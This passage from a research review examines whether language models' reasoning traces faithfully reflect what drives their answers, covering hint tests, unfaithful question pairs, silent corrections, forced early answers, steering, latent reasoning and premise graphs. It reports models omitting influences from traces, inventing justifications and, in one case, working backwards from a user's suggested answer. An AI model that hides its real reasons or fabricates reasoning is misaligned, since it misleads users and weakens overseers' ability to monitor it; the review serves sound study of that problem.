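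Gema and colleagues measured how often an answer followed the preference without the model saying it had decided to follow it. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in this rate between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

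Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also rated how far each answer seemed tailored to the user. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ratings scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read everything. Access to the trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

Neither this study nor Young's covers the closed flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results may not apply to the systems most people use.

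### Influences nobody planted

Because planted hints are artificial, critics can reasonably ask whether traces omit anything important in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without adding hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. A model that consistently answers no to both is probably basing its answers on something other than the geography it states.

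Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the traces that Arcuschin and colleagues show, it reasoned correctly from the two hemispheres on the first question, but on the second it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument might seem acceptable on its own, but the first implies that the answer to the second question is yes.

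The study used 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful under three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model's answers to that whole group of questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was one where the lean pointed to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had a rate of 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude's rate was this low partly because it often declined to answer. With a much larger thinking budget, it declined less often, and its rate rose slightly because it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or no answer.

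Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfect in Arcuschin and colleagues' study, yet in Chen and colleagues' study it failed to mention about three quarters of the hints that changed its answers. The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. A hint test counts only the answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those where no hidden bias had any effect. Their figure shows how often they could detect an unstated bias, but it is of little use for estimating how often the model would disclose one.

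The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, so that it reasons honestly but from different facts each time. This could explain many of the unfaithful pairs, since 52% of them in the median model involved inconsistent facts alone, such as two release dates for the same film. But it can't explain the 18% in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias inside a model before it began to reason, a kind of evidence discussed in the next section.

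Ambiguous questions were another problem. Earlier versions of the study reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%. These fell to between 0.04% and 13.5% as the researchers removed such questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, so small differences between the best models probably mean little.

### Errors that vanish between steps

Readers can also sometimes tell that a trace is incomplete without comparing it to anything else. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm as 16 cm, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. No step in the trace changes 16 to 13. Either the model recomputed the length without writing it down, or it never used the 16.

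*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2024 paper on error recovery, distinguishes faithful recovery, where the model points out its mistake and then fixes it, from unfaithful recovery, where it carries on as if the mistake had never happened. Recovering from an error isn't suspicious in itself, because only the unfaithful kind leaves the explanation incomplete.

Silent corrections are hard to count from correct answers alone. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. An unfaithful step here is one that departs from the text, not necessarily one that misdescribes the model's own process. In some of these cases, the model relied on remembered facts that happened to be right. In others, it partly detected the problem and adjusted its conclusion in writing.

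Barez and colleagues cite Arcuschin and colleagues for silent corrections, but the main text of that paper's 2026 version instead documents what it calls unfaithful illogical shortcuts. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every positive whole number $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for $n = 1$ and tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which didn't work. It then said that "careful examination" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

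The model may have remembered the answer or guessed it, but either way the stated steps don't explain how it got there. Among the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, those trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often. In a separate conversation, the strongest models classified their own shortcuts as illogical, so an inability to recognise the error probably doesn't explain why they took them.

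### Reports given after the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, described earlier, is often cited as evidence that reasoning traces are unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues found that one route estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two routes gave 95.

The model described carrying digits after it had answered 95, so the description could not have contributed to that answer. This example doesn't show what would happen if the model wrote out the carrying first and used those lines to reach the answer.

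Another experiment shows why a model's trace should be considered separately from its later explanation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a thought, such as "I should avoid Lincoln", into a model's trace and checking whether the answer changed. It often did. But DeepSeek-R1's explanations of its changed answers mentioned the inserted thought only 5.1% of the time when it was extreme and 35.3% of the time when it was more plausible. Reading the trace would have revealed more about why the answer changed than asking the model.

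A different case from Lindsey and colleagues is better evidence about traces. The prompt gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and included the user's own answer, 4. The trace gave the cosine as 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to reach 4. The internal analysis indicated that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing 0.8 because multiplying it by 5 gives 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and reached the same result whatever the user suggested.

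So the same model wrote one trace that reflected its computation and one that did not. These examples can't show how common either kind is, because they come from a small model and the prompts were hand-picked with a good idea of what the analysis would find.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava distinguish incomplete traces from unfaithful ones. In hint tests, they argue, a trace that omits a hint may only be incomplete, because the hint may have been lost when the model's reasoning was compressed into text. A missing hint is therefore not enough to prove a trace unfaithful, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

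They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the traces that followed a hint did not mention it. They then applied two other tests to those traces. The first test replaced the whole trace with three dots and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings more than 20% passed, and in one setting 60% did. The second test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and counted the trace as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test passed for every task and hint.

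Neither result shows that the traces were complete. The first concerns whether the answer depends on the trace, and a model can use its trace and still omit what shaped it. The second covers only cases where the model gives the hinted answer even without a trace. It suggests that the trace and the answer draw on the same knowledge, but not that the answer came from the trace.

Their mediation analysis is more informative. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the trace the model writes for it, and $c_h$ the trace it writes when the prompt contains a hint. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect of the hint is the average of

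$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

The model sees the question without the hint, but with a trace written when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the trace has carried some of the hint's effect. With the professor hint, this happened for all three small models on every task, even though none of the traces mentioned the professor. This is good evidence that such traces affect the answer. They are like the storm claim in the previous section, where loyalty status led the model to write an argument and the argument led to the answer.

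Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a larger budget would bring the hint out. They did not lengthen the traces, because a model may stop early anyway. Instead they drew many samples. If $n$ samples gave the hinted answer and $c$ of them mentioned the hint (a count here, not a trace), the chance that a random set of $k$ includes at least one mention is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

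The paper calls the average of this "faithful@k". With the professor hint, it reached about 90% at $k = 16$ for one small model, Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the other kinds of hint, more samples made little difference.

The 90% figure can arise even if most traces never mention the hint. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time. Most users see only one trace, so they would see no mention 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, the curves should rise in a similar way for every hint. But random mentions can also produce a nearly flat curve if the chance per trace is very low. At 0.5% per trace, 16 attempts would yield a mention only about 8% of the time. The result shows that some models can mention the professor, but it doesn't show that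 a lack of space stopped them, and a sentence about the professor's opinion would take up very little room.

In a one-sentence reply, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount remains a dangerous risk. This doesn't address the argument about compression. They could give a better reply based on their definition of completeness, which requires a trace to include the critical causal factors. A hint that changed the answer is critical by the design of the test, so a trace that omits it is incomplete even if every line in the trace affected the answer.

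Zaman and Srivastava are right that the word "unfaithful" covers different faults. A trace that leaves out the professor and presents its other reasons as sufficient gives a false picture of why the model chose C. A trace that describes one of several parallel calculations may only be partial. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a trace that hides an internal shortcut "lossy, not false". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports traces that state no incorrect cause but still don't let a reader predict what the model will do. Either fault is a problem for a reader who wants the trace to explain the answer, but a false picture is worse than a partial one because it points the reader to the wrong cause.

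### What a high disclosure rate would show

If a future model mentioned 99% of the hints that changed its answers, someone reading its traces could expect to learn about influences of that kind. This would help catch a model that had found an answer key. Developers can already raise the rate through training, as a later section describes.

Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate of disclosing hints would not show that the other steps in the trace had any effect, or that the trace included every important factor. A model might disclose every hint but never mention a lean towards answering "no". A hint is easy to quote, since it is a short piece of text in the prompt, while the lean is not written anywhere.

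A model could also score 99% by mentioning every hint it saw, whether or not it used the hint. System B could do the same by adding "the passenger is a member" to every member's printout. To rule this out, testers would need to report how often the model credits a hint when its answer did not change, alongside the usual rate.

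## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

A reasoning trace might mention every influence on an answer and still have no effect on that answer. Researchers have several ways to test whether the answer depends on the trace, all of which can mislead. They cut the trace short, alter or delete steps, let the model rewrite the trace from some point, or read and manipulate the model's internal activity.

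### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) stopped reasoning traces partway and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences as after all ten, the last eight didn't change it. An airline model that answers "payable" after writing only P1 doesn't seem to need P2 or P3.

How much answers depended on the trace varied a lot between tasks. They depended on it most in AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest the model may have relied on its trace there because it couldn't do those tasks well without one. Across tasks, though, dependence was not strongly correlated with how much a trace improved accuracy.

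Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied the same idea to newer reasoning models. After each sentence of a trace, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning section, added the opening of an answer and recorded how the model completed it. This gives a series $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning at all. The last change comes at

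$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

or at $-1$ if the answer never changes. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B. The tasks were four-option questions, maths problems with short numerical answers, writing a search query and choosing a tool from a list.

Their headline result is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These figures are closest to a smoothed version of the data, which ignores changes that don't persist. In the unsmoothed data, the averages over the four tasks are 43% and about 550 tokens. Either way, an average hides how much the tasks differ:

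| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, GPT-OSS-20B (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| Four-option questions | 58.6% | 50.3% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 88.4% |
| Maths problems | 19.4% | 8.0% |

So "decide early and explain later" describes these models well when they choose a tool but poorly when they do maths. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to detect when the current answer would be the final one. Stopping at that point saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per query and lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points. But stopping before any reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 15 points on the four-option questions and 60 on the maths problems.

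A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop, which may be no more than a guess. With four options, a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. Recording only the favourite option also hides changes in confidence. The probability of option C might rise from 40% to 95% over the course of a trace, and the series would show C throughout. (A later section describes a measure of how probable the answer already is at the first step.)

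### An early answer that is later checked

Even if the model settled on an answer early, it may have used the later steps to check that answer. A System C, for example, might guess "payable" from the passenger's opening sentence, then look up the length and cause of the delay, and change its answer if either rules out payment. On a valid claim from a loyalty member, the forced answers of both System B and System C would be "payable" throughout. On a member's claim for a storm delay, only C would switch to "not payable".

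C's checks matter even on the valid claim, because a different finding would have changed the answer. B would have found some way to pay the member whatever the records showed, so B's argument doesn't affect the answer. We can't use a series of forced answers to distinguish B from C on a claim where the check succeeds.

The last change can also be identified only in hindsight, because when C first writes "payable", nobody yet knows whether the check will succeed. Datta and colleagues therefore describe the tokens after the last change as an upper bound on what perfect early stopping could save. To find out whether those tokens contain real checks, researchers have to make a check fail, for example by changing a step so that it contradicts the early answer.

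### Altering or deleting steps

Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test by adding mistakes to traces. The results broadly agreed with those from cutting traces short, and answers on AQuA and LogiQA again depended most on the trace.

One problem with editing a trace is that the result may be unlike anything the model would write. Suppose a capable model gets an easy question and a trace that contains a planted mistake. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that the more helpful response is probably to ignore the mistake and give the right answer, yet the test would count this as unfaithful. The test might also wrongly count a model as faithful when it follows a planted falsehood because the statements in its own traces are usually true, even though it would never have written that one itself.

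Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them trained specially to reason. The four tasks had yes-or-no answers: spotting anachronisms, judging whether a conclusion follows from premises, judging whether behaviour is acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and edited the reasoning trace in two ways. In one edit, they replaced the trace with three dots. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small changes so that the trace implied the opposite answer without stating it.

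On the anachronism task, where a typical sentence has a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima, deleting the trace changed only 2% to 14% of the answers, depending on the model. The misleading trace changed 52% to 78%. Either test alone would give a very different impression of how much the trace matters. Cox and colleagues suggest that the answer forms early but stays open to revision, which would explain both results. That would make these models more like System C than System B, at least when the trace contradicts their early answer. The results don't show that the models' own unaltered traces ever contradict it.

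Deletion can also disturb a model for reasons other than the loss of its reasoning. Across 20 combinations of model and task, it changed more than 20% of the answers in only two. The largest figure was 52%, for Gemma 2 9B on the sports task. When a prompt told that model to answer without reasoning, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 89.0% when it reasoned. Those accuracies imply that without a trace it should lose no more than about a quarter of its correct answers. The three dots, in a prompt whose worked examples all contained reasoning, probably account for many of the remaining changes. Zaman and Srivastava used a single set of three dots because they had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

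### Letting the model rewrite the trace

Resampling avoids unnatural edits. A researcher keeps the trace up to some step, lets the model write the rest many times, and counts the final answers. Doing this once with step $s_i$ kept and once with the model free to write something else there gives an estimate of

$$p(y \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_i) - p(y \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. Every trace in the comparison is one the model might really have written.

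The model may have used the step even if the difference is small. If someone removes P1 from the airline trace, the model can read the claim again and write another line saying that the flight was more than three hours late. The answer then stays the same because the model has replaced the missing step. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, and it describes the traces a model tends to write, whereas a reader usually wants to know about one particular trace.

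Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a cheaper method, AttriCoT, for studying a single trace. It deletes one sentence at a time from the question or the trace, runs the model over what remains, and records how probable each later sentence still is. The model doesn't have to write anything new. AttriCoT then fits a linear equation for each sentence $y_t$ in the output:

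$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s \text{ present}] + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau \text{ present}]$$

Here $x_s$ is a sentence of the question, $y_\tau$ is an earlier sentence of the output, and each bracket equals 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. A large $\beta_{\tau,t}$ means that sentence $\tau$ made sentence $t$ much more probable. Most earlier methods measured only each step's effect on the final answer. AttriCoT can show that P3 influenced the line "the delay had no extraordinary cause", and that this line influenced the conclusion.

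AttriCoT was tested on four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems. The test deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the target sentence fell. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of the closest competing method. The test closely resembles the way AttriCoT computes its scores, which gives AttriCoT some advantage. When the models themselves ranked the sentences by importance, their rankings scored at most about half as well as AttriCoT's.

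If two sentences both state the length of the delay, deleting either one may change little, so both get low importance scores. A sentence may also raise the probability of a later one only because the two share words. Deleting sentences also leaves gaps that the model would not normally produce, so this method has the problem of unnatural edits too.

In the scores, the question strongly influenced the first sentences of a trace. Its influence then declined before rising again to a peak between about halfway and four fifths of the way through, with later peaks on harder problems. Wei and colleagues interpret this pattern as the model reaching an answer and then checking it against the question, an interpretation they plan to test. If they are right, the model uses some of the text after its answer has stabilised to check that answer. A similar pattern could also appear if the model restates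 the question before giving its answer.

### Reading and steering internal activity

Another approach is to look for the answer inside the model before it writes anything. The signs of bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found before a model began to reason are evidence of this kind. The most direct test comes from Cox and colleagues, who recorded the internal activity of their five models at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace. For each model and task they averaged the activity over 500 training examples, separately for those where the model went on to answer yes and those where it answered no:

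$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The difference $\mathbf{w}$ serves as a probe. The more closely the activity on a new question points in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

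| Task | Probe score across the five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the first word of reasoning. They were weakest on logical deduction, the task where a trace helped most overall. For example, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task rose from 65.4% to 89.6% with a trace.

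Qwen 2.5 7B was right about 75% of the time on anachronisms without a trace and 87% with one, even though the probe predicted its final answers perfectly in advance. If the answer was fixed before the first step, the steps can't have caused the improvement. The prompts may have caused it, because only those that asked for reasoning included four worked examples with reasoning. Comparing accuracy with and without a trace can therefore overstate the trace's contribution.

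A probe can predict a model's answer before the model has chosen it. For example, a probe on an airline model might detect that the passenger mentioned a storm, which would predict many refusals before the model had applied any rule. Cox and colleagues accept a similar point, concluding that their probes detect general concepts, such as "impossible", that happen to determine the answer on a given task.

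They also tested whether the direction $\mathbf{w}$ affects the model's answer. On questions the model had got right, they pushed it towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to its activity at every token as it wrote, a technique called steering. In every combination of model and task, this flipped more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. The gap was widest for the two largest models, whose answers changed least under the random pushes.

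Some of the steered traces invented facts to fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". Others stated true premises and drew the opposite conclusion. One noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement. Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes show the answer bypassing the written reasoning. However, they steered the model while it wrote both the trace and the answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer begins. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, GPT-5-mini judged that 47 had only false premises, 40 had only an invalid inference, and 108 had both faults. The number with both faults suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

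In GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, the probes scored considerably lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering had little more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms. They suggest that training models to reason moves most of the computation that decides the answer into the trace. This fits the finding by Datta and colleagues that the same model changed its answer at least once on about nine in ten maths problems. But steering may have failed only because this method doesn't suit the model.

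Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it answers directly as when it answers after a trace. They studied five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal activity into many features that each correspond roughly to one concept, showed which features were active at the answer in both cases. They then removed the shared features and measured the fall in the answer's probability,

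$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the activity before the removal and $\mathbf{r}'$ the activity after it.

The overlap was fairly high, and removing the shared features reduced the probability far more than removing the same number of other active ones. But the degree of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Examples with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, when 50% would mean no relationship. Wang and colleagues call the correlations "negligible to weak". They also found that some features with a large effect matched nothing in the written trace. A trace can therefore be about the right concepts without showing how much those concepts contributed.

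Wang and colleagues treat a large $\Delta p$ as a sign of faithfulness, but their study doesn't establish whether answers depend on traces. When a model answers directly, there is no trace for the answer to depend on. Removing features had a similarly large effect when the model answered after a trace, but this shows only that the answer depends on those features, not that the written steps produced them. The study also included only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, which excludes every case in which the trace changed the answer, where dependence is easiest to see.

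### When the model needs its trace

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue instead that on hard enough tasks the trace is a necessary part of the computation. If a problem needs more successive operations than fit into one run of the model, the model has to write down some intermediate results for later runs to use. Theoretical work cited in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) supports this by showing that writing tokens lets a model perform more successive operations and solve harder classes of problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that prompting a model to think out loud increases the share of the relevant computation that happens in natural language.

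I find this argument convincing, but it shows only that a model solving such a problem must write something useful. Some lines in the trace may be necessary while others are padding, and the necessary lines may not mean what they appear to mean. For example, the Catalan program that added ten to every number needed its list just as much as the unaltered version did.

The experiments mostly show that answers depend more on the written reasoning when tasks are harder. Probes did worst on logical deduction, and forced answers changed most often in maths. Wei and colleagues also cite work by Von Arx and Deng (2025) suggesting that traces may be more faithful on harder tasks. This dependence seems to vary with how hard the task is for the particular model. Wei and colleagues note evidence from Lanham and colleagues that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones. A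 larger model can presumably do more of the same problem in a single run.

Difficulty can also exceed what reasoning can fix. Datta and colleagues repeated their test on three harder sets of questions:

| Questions | Correct | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% |
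| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% |

The model's answers were most stable on the questions it almost always got wrong. It may have made a guess that its reasoning could neither confirm nor overturn. On the AIME competition problems, it usually succeeded and kept changing its answer until late in the trace. There were only a few AIME problems, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern makes sense. An answer should depend most on the reasoning when the model can't answer immediately but can solve the problem by reasoning.

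### Reasoning that leaves no readable text

The necessity argument assumes that extra computation has to pass through readable words. Lanham and colleagues tested one alternative by replacing traces with meaningless filler tokens, up to the length of an ordinary trace. Filler didn't work as well as the traces, so they concluded that extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. This result doesn't hold for every model and task, because the experiments with rows of dots described earlier found problems where filler helped.

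Latent reasoning models are designed to reason without writing words. At each step, the model feeds its internal state back in as a list of numbers, called a latent token, instead of turning it into a word. It writes words only when it gives its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, building each on two small language models and allowing six latent tokens per question.

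The researchers first cut the latent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach their usual answer, whereas comparable models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their trace. In another experiment, models with identical training did about equally well with latent tokens and with no reasoning at all, so the high scores in earlier work probably came from the training. That work had suggested that Coconut solved these puzzles by exploring many paths at once in its latent tokens.

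School maths problems did require latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each latent token into the ten words or numbers it most resembled, then searched for the steps of a correct solution. One problem asked how long someone spent on three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the right order. When the search could also take numbers from the question, it found a full solution for 65% to 93% of the problems answered correctly, depending on the model. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time.

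These models therefore seem to do school maths in roughly the expected way, even though they write none of it down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that this evidence is correlational, since finding the steps doesn't prove that the model used them. They also changed numbers in the questions and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. In 93% of the problems that the best model answered correctly, at least one of three such changes worked for every step, and in 67% all three did. But both designs learned from written solutions, which may be why their latent tokens resemble them. A model that learned to reason in latent tokens from the start might be much harder to read.

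Ordinary models can also come to need less written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) write in an OpenAI report, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that reasoning without a written trace improves when the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. A new model may then immediately answer a problem that its predecessor had to work through in writing, so evidence that one model's answers depend on the trace can't be assumed to hold for the next.

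## How can the logical links between steps be made explicit and checked?

Even when an answer depends on the written steps, the steps may not support it. A model can derive its answer from its trace whether or not it has read the airline's policy correctly. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to know what each step relies on and whether it follows from that.

### What a clear link requires

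"The crew shortage made the flight four hours late, so the claim is payable" is hard to check because it runs several claims together. A clear link has four features. The step makes a single claim, it names its premises, the reader can tell what kind of inference it is, and someone has a way to check that the claim follows. The kind of inference matters because each kind needs a different check:

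| Kind of inference | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The cause was a crew shortage, and crew shortages are not extraordinary, so the cause was not extraordinary | Ask whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false |
| Calculation | The flight was due at 14:00 and arrived at 18:10, so it was more than three hours late | Redo the sum |
| Generalisation | The airline paid its last 40 claims for crew shortages, so it does not treat them as extraordinary | Look for exceptions |
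| Best explanation | The weather was clear, the aircraft was sound and two crew members were missing, so a crew shortage caused the delay | Look for other causes that fit the records |

P1, P2 and P3 are premises in the airline argument, but each can also be the conclusion of an earlier step, as the table shows.

### The argument as a graph

The airline argument looks like this, with an arrow from each premise to the step that relies on it. I is the intermediate step that the delay had no extraordinary cause, and C is the conclusion that the claim is payable.

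```
P2 ---+
      +---> I ---+
P3 ---+          |
                 +---> C
P1 --------------+
P4 --------------+
```

Suppose the model leaves out P3 and writes, "The cause was a crew shortage, so it was not extraordinary." This reads smoothly, and many readers would accept it. In the graph, P2 is now the only premise for I, so a reader can check whether P2 is enough to support I. It is not, because it doesn't settle whether a crew shortage counts as extraordinary. The inference also needs P3, the premise most open to dispute.

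The gap shows up only if someone asks that question. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to draw such graphs from finished traces. For each step, the model must pick the earlier steps that are necessary and jointly sufficient for it, without adding facts that the trace left out. This rule stops the model from improving the argument, but it also means the model can't include P3 and might draw an arrow from P2 to I that looks like any other.

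Much of the work on such graphs goes back to *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021). Trained annotators wrote 1,840 trees that connect known facts to the answers of school science questions, taking about 20 minutes per tree. Each step had to make one inference, and the tree had to include everything a young child would need to know. A step's conclusion had to be something "a person would typically infer", which is a looser standard than strict logic.

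They then trained a model to write trees in a compact notation, in which the airline argument would be "P2 & P3 -> I; P1 & P4 & I -> C". When the model received exactly the right facts, 35.3% of its trees matched the human ones perfectly. This fell to 25.6% with irrelevant facts mixed in, and to 2.9% when the system had to find the facts in a large collection. The scoring was strict, since people who read 50 trees from the easiest version judged 58% valid.

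Current models are far stronger, so those percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing. Of the steps that Dalvi and colleagues classified as faulty, 47% relied on knowledge that the step did not cite, the same fault as leaving out P3, and another 41% merely repeated one of their premises. The model received the correct answer along with the question, so even a perfect tree was a post-hoc justification.

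### Checking each step against its own premises

Once each step has named premises, a checker can ignore the rest of the trace. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises $\mathcal{P}_i$ of a step $s_i$ by two conditions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be 1 if someone can verify the step from the given premises and 0 if not. Then

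$$\mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{p\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } p \in \mathcal{P}_i$$

The premises have to be enough, and none of them can be spare. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the trace up to each step and lists the step's premises.
2. The model checks the step for mathematical errors on its own, and for logical errors against its listed premises only.
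3. A program follows the arrows and marks any sound step that relies on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error.

The third stage distinguishes faulty inferences from valid inferences that rest on a false premise, which can look alike. For example, if a model calculates a delay as five hours instead of two and then concludes that it exceeds three hours, the second step follows logically from the first. Correcting the first step may be enough.

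They tested this on traces that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote for four sets of maths problems. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. A manual check of 71 samples found four discrepancies in the premises and five in the error labels. Llama 3.1 70B found more than 96% of the premises on every set, though on harder problems about 30% of the steps it listed were not premises. An extra premise does less damage than a missing one, because the checker can still verify the step.

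Finding errors was harder. These are the shares of steps that two models classified correctly, in traces that had reached a wrong answer to a school maths problem:

| Step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole trace | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole trace | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Contains an error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
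| Sound, but relies on an error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The last row shows the biggest gain, but that gain doesn't come only from the narrower view. With the whole trace, the model had to recognise accumulation errors itself, whereas with premises the program found them by following the arrows. The middle row is a better test of whether irrelevant text distracts a checker, and the gain there is smaller.

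The method also raises more false alarms. On traces with correct answers to competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. Every model was better at detecting errors that GPT-4o had planted than errors that arose naturally, so tests with planted errors probably make checkers look better than they are.

Outside mathematics, citing premises can be difficult. In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Li, Wan and Sui (2025) had Llama 3 8B analyse traces for logic questions taken from reading-comprehension tests. The model scored 75.3 out of 100 for listing the conditions in a question and 47.3 for identifying the statements in a trace. Its score fell to 20.2 when it also had to match each statement with the right evidence, and to 11.6 when it also had to judge whether the evidence supported the statement. Finding the evidence seems at least as big a problem for this small model as judging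 the logic, since the score fell by more than half at the matching stage. Li and colleagues, however, conclude that judging the logic is the bottleneck.
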